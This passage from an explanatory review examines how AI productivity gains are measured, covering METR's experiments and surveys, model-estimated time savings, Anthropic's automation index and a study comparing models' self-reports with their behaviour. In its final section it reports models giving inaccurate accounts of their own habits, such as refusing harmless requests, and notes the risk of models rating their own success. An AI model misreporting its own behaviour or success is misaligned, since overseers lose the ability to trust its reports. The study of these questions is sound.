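| 47 new developers, second experiment | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means that tasks took less time. METR's post reports a "speedup of -18%" for the returning developers, which is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, wrongly reports that the original group's estimate was essentially unchanged in the follow-up, when its sign had reversed.

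Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data an unreliable signal of how much AI helps, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were the least willing to take part, so the estimate is probably too low for developers in general. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave reluctant developers less reason to join.

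Between 30% and 50% of developers withheld tasks, which biased the estimate in the same direction. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI shortens seven of them to 1.9 hours each and the other three to half an hour each, which reduces the total from 20 hours to 14.8, or by 26%. If the developer withholds those three, the measured reduction is only 5%.

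Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, work without AI would look faster than it is, and the gain from AI would again look too small.

Other problems could push the estimate either way. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. If they counted that time towards both tasks, AI would look slower than it was. If they counted only the minutes spent giving instructions, leaving out the time lost switching between tasks, it would look faster. Some also said that the quality of the finished work differed with AI. The timings would understate AI's benefit if it led developers to write more tests, and overstate it if it led them to accept worse code.

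The bias may be limited, since METR says selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for larger gains within the submitted data. The overall speedup was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The highest estimate for a single developer was 25%. These results suggest that withholding tasks with large expected savings lowered the average, but they cannot show by how much, because nobody timed the withheld tasks.

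### What 349 technical workers reported

METR's survey ran from February to April 2026. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR warns that those who did may have unusual views on AI.

The median speed gain of 3x came from a single question, while the median value gains of 1.4x to 2x came from three. According to *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?*, a Financial Times article, the value questions asked:

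- how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement;
- how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- what fraction of their current value the respondent could produce if AI became unavailable.

For one of these questions, METR also asked about other years. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

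METR could check the answers to the three value questions against each other. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to do one month's work should produce half as much value without it, so the answer to the third question should be roughly the reciprocal of the answer to the second, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy. It had also expected people to say they would need more copies of themselves than months, because splitting work between people adds overhead, but the answers did not clearly show this. The value measures were moderately correlated.

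METR also gave each respondent points for suspicious answers, such as shares of working time that added up to 150% or more. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for having too many points, but about two thirds had at least one suspicious answer. Checks like these can catch careless respondents, but not someone who overestimates the gains from AI by the same amount in every answer.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR offers four possible explanations:

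- They know that people overestimated AI in the first experiment, and this makes their answers more accurate.
- They know about that result but give it too much weight.
- They do different kinds of work from other respondents.
- They have less freedom to switch to work where AI is especially valuable.

METR weakly favours the first explanation. The survey can't distinguish between the four explanations, because they all predict low answers. METR's analysis of its staff's coding transcripts can't either, since it covers only work done with AI. A better test would be to time METR employees and other people on the same kinds of task. If the first explanation is right, the employees' estimates should match the timings, and if the second is right, the estimates should be too low.

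At the other extreme, seven people reported gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public results of the AI-assisted work in two cases and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. It doubted two more reports because the descriptions did not fit what it knew of AI agents' abilities. In a fifth case, the agents seemed to do an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

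These were the most extreme answers in the survey, which are the most likely to contain large errors, so they are weak evidence about the median respondent. METR thinks averages as high as those reported are plausible, but suspects that people might have given lower answers if they had thought longer.

Responses to a question about money gave some support to the larger answers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence because responses varied widely and Claude had estimated the salaries. Employees may also undervalue AI here, because much of the benefit goes to their employer.

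### Why speed gains can exceed value gains

AI changes which tasks people choose to do, so the speed gain depends on which list of tasks the calculation uses. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) distinguishes between *old tasks*, which a person would do without AI, and *new tasks*, which the same person does once AI is available. Under simplifying assumptions:

speed gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed gain on new tasks

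For example, an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but does not help with documents. If the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, they finish four documents and eight pull requests.

The old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed gain of 1.33x. The new tasks now take eight hours instead of the 12 they would have taken without AI, a gain of 1.5x. METR defines value in this example as the square root of documents times pull requests, so value rises from 4 to 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

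The differences become larger if AI saves more time. METR's other example has pull requests that take five hours without AI and one hour with it:

| Effect of AI on pull requests | Speed gain, old tasks | Value gain | Speed gain, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| Five times as fast | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |

The gains of 2.24x in value and 3x in speed on new tasks are close to the survey's highest median for value and its median for speed. A worker could therefore give both answers without exaggerating either. METR was surprised that the gap in the survey was not larger. If someone spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and nothing else changes, the speed gain is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, even though the website may be worth very little.

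METR calls a task like this a "Cadillac task" if it adds little value and people do it only because AI has made it quick. The inequality assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. The developers in the first experiment did not know how much AI helped, so the inequality may not hold in practice.

### A procedure for reading a disagreement

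An analyst who finds a gap between a report and a direct measurement can ask five questions in this order:

1. Is the gap larger than random error would produce?
2. Do the two measures capture the same quantity?
3. Do they cover the same tasks and people?
4. Do they cover the same period?
5. If so, which measure is biased, and in which direction?

Bias comes last because any of the other four could explain a gap between two unbiased measures.

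#### Random error

The analyst should first convert both results to the same unit. A speed gain of 3x means 67% less time, and a task that takes 19% longer has a speed gain of 0.84x. On a log scale, the gap in standard errors is

z = |log x − log y| / √(SE_x² + SE_y²)

In the first experiment, the believed time ratio was 0.80 and the measured ratio was 1.19. Their natural logarithms are −0.22 and 0.17, a gap of about 0.4. The standard error of each logarithm is the width of its 95% interval, also in logs, divided by 3.92. If the published interval is a 95% interval, the standard error of the measured ratio's logarithm is 0.08, so the gap is about five standard errors.

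This leaves out the sampling error of the average belief. That error would have to be more than twice the error of the timings to reduce the gap to two standard errors. With 16 developers, individual beliefs would then typically differ from the average by a factor of about two.

In the second experiment, the results for returning and new developers (−18% and −4%) differ by one standard error, so chance could easily explain the difference. The change from +19% to −18% between the two experiments is about 2.3 standard errors, assuming the samples are independent. Chance is a less likely explanation for this change, but the tools, pay and choice of tasks had also changed.

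#### Different quantities

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, show how much the answer can depend on the quantity. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. Developers who adopted autocomplete and both kinds of AI agent, those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone, had these cumulative gains:

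| Output | Gain |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Each output is closer than the one above it to something people can use, and the gain shrinks at every step. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks where people still have to do the work, such as reviewing code. They also examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They could not tell from the data whether the additional apps were poor or people had not discovered them yet.

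The study was not a randomized experiment, and it excluded software that companies use only internally. Even so, a programmer who reports writing code three times as fast and a manager who sees only 30% more releases can both be right.

A more general version of the formula in Kwa's note shows how a bottleneck limits the overall gain:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the overall gain, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and g is the gain in coding speed. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. The Cobb-Douglas version sets σ = 1. With β = 0.5, a threefold gain in coding speed then gives an overall gain of 1.73x.

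Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage of software production and human effort at the next. With that value in the formula, a threefold gain in coding speed gives 1.55x overall, and an eightfold gain gives 1.95x. Infinitely fast coding would give only 2.52x. These figures are illustrative, because an elasticity for stages of software production may not apply to Kwa's division between coding and other research work.

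The quantities differ even more at Anthropic. In informal polls in October 2026, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated from the company's internal data that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of benchmarks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because employees had answered with little effort. But employees were estimating their individual speed, while the index measures the whole company's progress, so both figures could be accurate.

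The 1.9x estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4x if other developers' models are included. Outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

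Measures of different quantities can also agree. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said AI had increased their productivity. In activity logs, the number of characters typed per month grew by 587 each month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. Both results are positive, but more typing is only weak evidence of higher productivity.

#### Different tasks and people

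METR's 2026 survey asked people about all their work, while its experiments covered programming tasks that developers had selected and described in advance. Academics and doctoral students were 37% of the survey's respondents, but the experiments recruited experienced open-source programmers. The survey's median speed gain of 3x is far above the interval for the returning developers, which has an upper limit corresponding to 1.6x. Random error in the timings therefore can't explain the gap, but differences in the tasks or people could.

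The best solution is to ask people about the same tasks that the researchers time. METR knows of only one study, its own first experiment, that collected survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure. If the samples overlap only partly, the analyst can compare just the tasks or occupations that appear in both.

#### Different periods

Surveys of AI's effect on productivity have generally found larger gains than field experiments have. But apart from METR's experiments, most of the experimental data come from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are from 2025 or later. Better AI models may therefore explain part of the difference. In METR's survey, answers to the same question rose from 1.3x for March 2025 to 2x for March 2026.

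The first experiment should therefore be compared with what people recalled about March 2025, near the middle of the experiment. The recalled gain of 1.3x is still far from the measured 0.84x, although it is a gain in value and comes from different people. It matches the developers' forecast of 24% less time, which is equivalent to 1.32x. METR presents this match as evidence that the survey reflects what people typically believe, but the forecast was wrong, so the match doesn't show that the belief is accurate.

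#### Bias

In the first experiment, the reports and timings measured the same quantity for the same tasks, people and period, and the gap between them was much larger than random error, which leaves bias as the explanation. The screen recordings and the alternative outcome measures support the timings, so the bias was probably in the developers' beliefs.

The 2026 survey and the second experiment do not match well enough to support such a direct conclusion, but the analyst can still write down the likely direction of each bias. If the survey overstates the speed gain on ordinary programming tasks and the experiment understates it, the true gain for programmers like the returning ones is probably between 1.22x and 3x. That range is wide and depends on both judgements about bias being correct. If both measures were biased in the same direction, the true gain could be outside it.

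A survey's wording can also bias its results. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, warns that positively framed questions may record negative experiences as neutral disagreement. For example, if a survey asks whether people agree that AI makes them faster, a programmer who has become slower can only disagree, just like one who noticed no change.

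A new experiment can remove a suspected cause of bias. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour performance, a speedup of 1.8x.

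Nobody could withhold tasks in this design, and nobody had to work without AI. The design also compares the time needed to reach the same result, so differences in quality matter less. But it covers only one task, and it measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, so it cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

### How much to trust surveys after the first experiment

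There are good reasons to trust surveys more than the first experiment suggests. That experiment had only 16 developers, who used early-2025 tools on projects they knew unusually well. They overestimated AI's effect, but people who do other work with better models may not. The second experiment's result also moved toward the developers' beliefs, and its known selection problems mean the real gain was probably larger. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026.

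People also sometimes underestimate the gains from AI. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) cites research in which participants underestimated how much GitHub Copilot had increased their productivity. In TFD's analysis, tasks that developers expected AI to shorten substantially did have larger gains than average. A survey can also include the enthusiasts and the tasks that dropped out of METR's second experiment.

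These arguments support the direction of the reported gains much more than their size. A 12% speedup on the tasks with the highest expectations is far below 3x. Better models can produce a real speedup where earlier reports of one were false, but people may still exaggerate its size. A survey that includes enthusiasts also depends on their judgement, and in the two extreme cases where METR could inspect the work, it judged that they had overstated the gain.

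Better questions and better-informed respondents might help. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers about the people they observe. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* favors surveying employees who understand the different definitions of a productivity gain over surveying an unbiased sample. Such employees would be less likely to confuse speed with value, but they might also have strong opinions about AI progress that bias their answers even when they understand the question.

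Dividing the new survey results by 1.49, the error from the first experiment, would reduce the reported speed gain from 3x to 2x. This correction assumes that different people, with different tools and a different mix of tasks, exaggerate by the same factor. Testing that assumption requires new reports and timings from the same people on the same work. METR also wants to survey the same respondents again, and could then compare their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 with what they report that month. That would test whether they can predict their own later answers, but both figures would still be self-reports.

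## Model-generated estimates checked against human records

Experiments on AI and productivity are becoming harder to run because many people no longer want to work without AI. But they leave detailed records of the work they do with it. A language model can read those records and estimate how much time AI saved, at a much lower cost than an experiment. Checking the estimates is difficult because nobody timed the same work without AI.

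### How a transcript becomes a time saving

A model reads the transcript and estimates how long a competent person would have needed to do the work without AI. The analyst then divides that estimate by the time the user spent on it with AI.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long tasks took with AI and how long they would have taken without it. For the time without AI, Claude was instructed to assume a professional with the necessary skills, background information and tools. For the time with AI, Claude had to infer from the text how long the user had spent typing, reading and checking. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI reduced the time by about 80%. In the most extreme cases, users took 11 minutes to develop teaching material that Claude estimated would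 otherwise take 4.5 hours.

These gains are larger than those in most experiments. Anthropic cites randomized trials that found time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, as well as slowdowns. One likely reason is that Claude has no record of the time people spend correcting its work after the conversation ends. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 20 minutes with it. If the user then spends another 30 minutes fixing the result, the saving falls from 80% to 50%.

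In its study of staff members' Claude Code transcripts, METR measured time with AI by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was directing several agents. The measure is approximate because one short message adds a full ten minutes, and time spent reading code adds nothing if the person types no message in that window.

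METR estimated the time without AI in two stages. GPT-4o summarised the agent's work but kept the code changes, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed. METR told GPT-5 to count only successful work and to give zero minutes to abandoned plans and to setting up agents.

Anthropic's original prompt did not tell Claude to leave out failed work. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) later adjusted the company's forecast of American productivity growth for tasks at which Claude failed, which lowered the forecast gain from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year.

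### Stable estimates can still be inaccurate

Anthropic first checked whether Claude's estimates depended on the wording of the prompt. It ran different versions of the prompt, for instance replacing "employee with appropriate skills" with "skilled professional", on 1,800 conversations each. The estimates from different versions correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on the log scale, so the wording mattered little. However, the same model read the same conversations each time and could have repeated the same mistakes.

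The second check compared Claude's estimates with recorded times. Programmers use tickets to describe bugs and planned changes, and the developers of some open-source projects had both estimated and tracked the time each ticket took. Anthropic calculated these correlations with the tracked times for 1,000 tickets:

| Source of the estimates | Rank correlation | Correlation of log times |
|---|---|---|
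| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tickets with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic's conclusion that Claude's estimates are only slightly less informative than the developers' is fair for ranking the tasks by length. On the log scale, however, the developers' estimates explain 45% of the variance in tracked times, and Claude's explain 21%. The developers had an advantage because they knew the code and how long similar tasks had taken, while Claude saw only each ticket's title and description.

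Sensitivity to wording can't explain Claude's lower correlation. If its estimates have a reliability of 0.9 and no other error, they should correlate at 0.95 (√0.9) with perfectly measured times. An analyst who ran only the first check would see correlations of about 0.9 and could not know that the correlation with tracked times was half as large.

Errors in the tracked times could explain part of the difference. Developers may forget to stop a timer or round their hours, and Anthropic does not report how accurate their records were. The developers' own correlation of 0.67 gives a rough limit. If their estimates and the tracked times have independent errors, the reliability of the tracked times must be at least 0.67², or 0.45. Claude's correlation with the true times is then at most

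0.46 / √(0.9 × 0.45) = 0.72

If the tracked times were perfect, it would be 0.48. This calculation assumes that Claude's reliability is the same for tickets as for conversations. It also fails if developers let their estimates influence their records, for example by logging four hours because they had predicted four hours. The tracked times could then have a reliability below 0.45. METR's first experiment checked reported times against screen recordings, which would also work here.

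Claude overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones. Some of this compression is expected even from a good estimator, because when a ticket's title gives little information about how long the work will take, the safest estimate is close to the average. If estimates minimise squared error on the log scale and correlate at 0.46 with the measured times, their standard deviation on that scale is 46% of that of the measured times. A tenfold range of measured times then corresponds to about a threefold range of estimates.

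Compression still distorts comparisons between occupations. Claude estimated an average of 2.0 hours for management tasks and 0.3 to 0.5 hours for food preparation, but Anthropic notes that the real difference may be larger.

The ticket test also differs from the main analysis it is meant to validate, in which Claude saw the completed conversation and wrote out its reasoning. In the test, Claude predicted the time from a short description without reasoning in writing first. Appel and colleagues found that written reasoning substantially improved the time estimates, so the test may understate Claude's accuracy on software conversations. It gives no evidence about other fields, and in November 2025 about two thirds of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, were not about computing or mathematics.

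### METR's 34 human estimates

METR had not measured how long the work in its own sessions would take without AI, so it compared its judge's estimates with human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one staff member estimated another eight using only the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge was within a factor of two to three of the human estimates on average, and the log correlation was 0.83. If the 34 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.68 to 0.91, but the real uncertainty is larger because four people made most of the estimates.

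METR's correlation of 0.83 compares a judge's estimates with human estimates, while the correlations in Anthropic's ticket test compare estimates with tracked times. METR points out that its figure is higher, but a judge can match human estimates closely and still be wrong if those estimates are inaccurate.

Suppose the METR staff's estimates were as accurate as the ticket developers', with a correlation of 0.67 with the true times. Let r_JH be the correlation between judge and humans, and r_HT the correlation between humans and the true times. The judge's correlation with the true times must then lie between the two values of

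r_JH·r_HT ± √((1 − r_JH²)(1 − r_HT²))

With correlations of 0.83 and 0.67, the judge's correlation with measured times could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.97, so the judge could be nearly useless or better than the humans. Comparing its estimates directly with measured times would avoid this ambiguity. The humans and the judge can also share a bias. For example, both may look at finished code and overlook the failed attempts an engineer would have made before reaching it.

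METR also compared the judge's estimates with the amount of code written. For one employee, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in estimated time. But the judge had seen the code changes, so a larger change could have raised its estimate even if it would not have taken longer to write.

METR then asked several staff members how many times faster they had completed their Claude Code work that day than they would have without it. Every self-estimate was below the figure calculated from that person's transcripts, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. In METR's first experiment, by contrast, self-reports had exaggerated the benefit of AI. The judge may have overestimated the speedup, or staff who knew about the earlier result may have overcorrected. METR suggests comparing transcript estimates with the results of a randomized experiment, which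 could distinguish between these explanations.

### Why METR calls its result a soft upper bound

The judge estimated the time an experienced software engineer would need, but METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have finished sooner. The judge also read each transcript separately, so if a user started again after a failed session, it could count the failed attempt as useful work. Nor could it detect when a later session had undone earlier progress. These errors all make the time saving look too large.

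The time saving also overstates value when people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's survey of its staff found that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was of this kind. In METR's sample of eight pull requests from one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Suppose someone spends two hours with AI on work that would have taken ten hours without it, a saving of 5x. If 4.7 of the ten hours are for tasks with almost no value, only 5.3 hours' worth of the work is useful, and the gain is closer to 2.7x.

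METR calls the bound "soft" because the true gain could occasionally be larger. Its transcripts cover only Claude Code, so they exclude AI help with other work. Suppose a researcher codes for four hours at 4x, spends two hours on chat-assisted work at 10x and has two hours of meetings at 1x. The whole-day gain is (16 + 20 + 2)/8, or 4.75x, which is higher than the 4x calculated from coding alone. METR considers this unlikely for the staff in its study.

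The person with the highest estimated time saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the other six. Running agents in parallel may increase the time saved, but METR could not establish that it caused the difference, and the additional tasks may have been less valuable.

Each person contributed about 760 transcripts on average, so random errors in individual estimates would mostly cancel out. But if the judge overestimated every task by 50%, METR's range of 1.5x to 13x would become 1x to 8.7x, and the person with the lowest figure would have saved no time.

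### Task length from usage data and from a benchmark

Estimated human times can also be used to measure a model's capability. METR's benchmark reports a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Appel and colleagues calculated a similar figure from one week of real usage in November 2025. They took one million conversations from Claude.ai and one million exchanges from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person and also judged whether it had succeeded. The researchers then fitted a line to the success rates of different types of task:

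| Source | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| METR's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 hours |
| METR's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| API usage | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai usage, extrapolated | About 19 hours |

The usage data predate Opus 4.5, so Sonnet 4.5 is the more relevant comparison. The API figure is fairly close to its benchmark result, but the Claude.ai figure is more than five times the API figure. Both come from the same week and the same method, so something other than the model's ability must strongly affect them. Appel and colleagues suggest that Claude.ai users can correct Claude and divide a long task into steps. The API data contain only single requests and responses.

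People also choose which tasks to give Claude, and if they avoid those they expect it to fail, the success rate will overstate how well it does on tasks in general. METR gives every model the same tasks, so its results are better for tracking progress. In usage data, the success rate might not rise with a better model if people respond by giving it harder work.

Errors in the estimated times also affect the usage figures. Random error flattens the fitted line of success rate against task length, and when average success is above 50%, a flatter line crosses 50% at a longer task length. Claude.ai conversations had an average estimated task length of 3.1 hours and a 67% success rate. As a rough illustration, a line from that point to 50% at 19 hours falls by about one percentage point per hour. If half of the variance in estimated times were random error, the true line would be twice as steep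 and would cross 50% at about 11 hours. Compression could have the opposite effect, because tasks that Claude estimates at 19 hours may take longer.

Because the line is so flat, small errors in judging success can also move the crossing by hours. If Claude overstated its success rate by five points at every task length, the crossing would move from 19 hours to about 14. Appel and colleagues compared their new classifiers with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts, and describe the classifiers as accurate in direction but not exact.

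Timing a skilled person for several days is expensive, and most of the longest tasks in METR's benchmark have estimated human times instead of measured ones. An analyst can compare estimates with measurements on tasks that have both, but these will mostly be shorter. Close agreement on them would not guarantee accurate estimates for long tasks, as the compression in the ticket test shows. If the estimates for all tasks near a model's horizon were 50% too long, a reported horizon of 12 hours should be 8 hours.

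Random error is also large for the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The benchmark could not set a tight upper limit because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. According to Anthropic, METR could only report a horizon of at least 16 hours for the later Claude Mythos Preview. For models this capable, the benchmark is too imprecise to serve as a reference standard for usage-based estimates.

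### Session labels checked against telemetry

A model's reading of a transcript is easier to check when software has logged what happened. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of work. Claude Code's automatic activity logs show whether a session added or deleted any lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions classified as creating or modifying code had code changes in the logs.

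This is better evidence of validity than agreement between two prompts, because the log does not depend on how a model interprets the session. But the 90% figure doesn't show how many sessions with code changes the classifier missed. It also needs to be compared with the share of other sessions that contained code changes, because if 85% of all sessions did, random labels would be right 85% of the time.

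The study counted a session as a *verified success* only if the classifier judged it successful and found at least one strong sign of success, such as passing tests, a matching code submission or confirmation from the user. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had at least partial success 89% of the time but verified success 34% of the time. The second figure is lower because it excludes partial successes, as well as full successes without strong evidence.

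Verified success still depends partly on a model, because classifiers searched the transcripts for evidence. It also depends on how people communicate. Managers had slightly higher rates of verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests this may be because managers are more likely to confirm when they get what they asked for.

Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. It compared its classifiers with a strong reference model and found that they agreed on most sessions, but two models can misread a session in the same way. Telemetry avoids this problem but can confirm only simple facts, such as whether code changed.

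### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much AI research and development is done by AI itself. The company's prototype index uses model ratings on a six-level scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

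According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Its own models made the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

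The records themselves are a source of error. If an engineer writes on Slack that Claude built a tool overnight but doesn't mention spending the morning planning it, an accurate reading of the message will still overstate Claude's role. The index therefore combines errors in staff members' descriptions with errors in Claude's ratings.

The earlier formula for correcting a judge's results shows how much the rating errors could matter. Suppose Claude correctly identified 90% of AL4 work but also gave that rating to 10% of lower-level work. The true share would be

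(0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%

If Claude wrongly rated 20% of lower-level work as AL4, the true share would be only 9%. But the February result makes such a high error rate less plausible. Claude rated less than 1% of all work as AL4 that month, so it can't have wrongly given that rating to much more than 1% of lower-level work. If the error rates were the same in August, nearly all of the increase would be real.

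However, the error rates could have risen. As AI takes over more of each task, more work may fall close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4, where mistakes are most likely. Changing the rating model could also affect the error rates. Appel and colleagues note that different Claude models can classify the same material differently, although the effects tend to be modest. Rating the February and August records with the same model would remove this source of error.

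A stronger check would compare the index with records of what people and agents actually did, just as Anthropic compared session labels with telemetry. In the Claude Code study, Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the decisions about how to carry out the work. If Anthropic's ratings are accurate, AL4 work should likewise show longer runs of activity between human instructions than AL3 work. Anthropic should have suitable data, since Mint reports that every action by agents on the company's main internal platform passes through an automated monitor.

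Action counts can't show who had the important ideas. To find out, researchers could ask the people who did the work to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. They would know about decisions nobody wrote down, although their memories could also be wrong.

Financial records could provide another comparison. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. One measure it proposes is capital's share of spending on AI research and development. A company can calculate this from its accounts without a model's interpretation, but the share would also rise if computer chips became more expensive.

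Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams and have them monitor measures like the index. The evaluators may not be free to publish everything they find. In METR's October 2026 assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was removed. For the index, evaluators could rate a random sample themselves and publish how often they agreed with Claude, which would reveal very little about the research.

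## Models' reports about themselves checked against their behaviour

A model can answer questions about its own dispositions, such as how cautious it is, and its own capabilities, such as whether it can fix a given bug. Researchers can check both kinds of self-report by observing what the same model does.

### A questionnaire about models' own habits

Several earlier studies had found that models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behaviour poorly. But psychologists wrote those questionnaires for people, and human traits might not fit models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about habits that vary between language models, such as refusing harmless requests or agreeing too readily with the user. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

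A factor analysis sorted 100 of the items into five traits:

- responsiveness: adapts to the user, structures answers and engages with the request;
- deference: stays within the request and withholds judgement;
- guardedness: acts cautiously and refuses ambiguous requests;
- boldness: gives original, confident and opinionated answers;
- verbosity: adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

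To observe behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each trait, that gave a model the chance to show the trait without requiring it. Each model answered each request five times, which produced 2,500 samples. Three language models judged all the samples, except those from their own developers' models, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

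| Trait | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Humans and judges agreed moderately well about how the models behave, but the models' self-reports were almost unrelated to the human ratings (mean correlation 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Random error in the human ratings doesn't explain the weak correlation. The ratings' reliabilities were between 0.31 and 0.62, so accurate self-reports could still have reached correlations of about 0.55 to 0.78.

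Guardedness is the clearest failure because it had the most reliable human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, which is 71% of the highest value that could be expected, although the confidence interval includes zero. But self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

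Self-report scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or more, but this high reliability applies to only one question format. Of the 300 items, 60 described a scenario and asked the model to choose a response. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on direct questions about the same habits (mean correlation −0.07).

The behavioural measure is also limited, because twenty requests are a small sample of what users ask, and a model that tends to refuse ambiguous requests may have had few chances to do so. Contreras also estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 with reasonable certainty would require about 50 models.

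### Self-reports that agree with judges but not with people

On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model judges but at only 0.18 with people. If one trait explained all three measures and their errors were independent, the correlation between self-report and humans would have to be at least

0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31

by the inequality for a single common factor. The observed 0.18 is lower, so a single trait does not fit these figures.

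The judges' ratings and the models' self-reports may reflect the same idea of a good assistant, one that people do not hold. Contreras checked whether the judges were simply responding to length, formatting or exclamation marks. After controlling for these, the correlation between self-reports and judges was still 0.67, so any shared bias lies in something harder to count.

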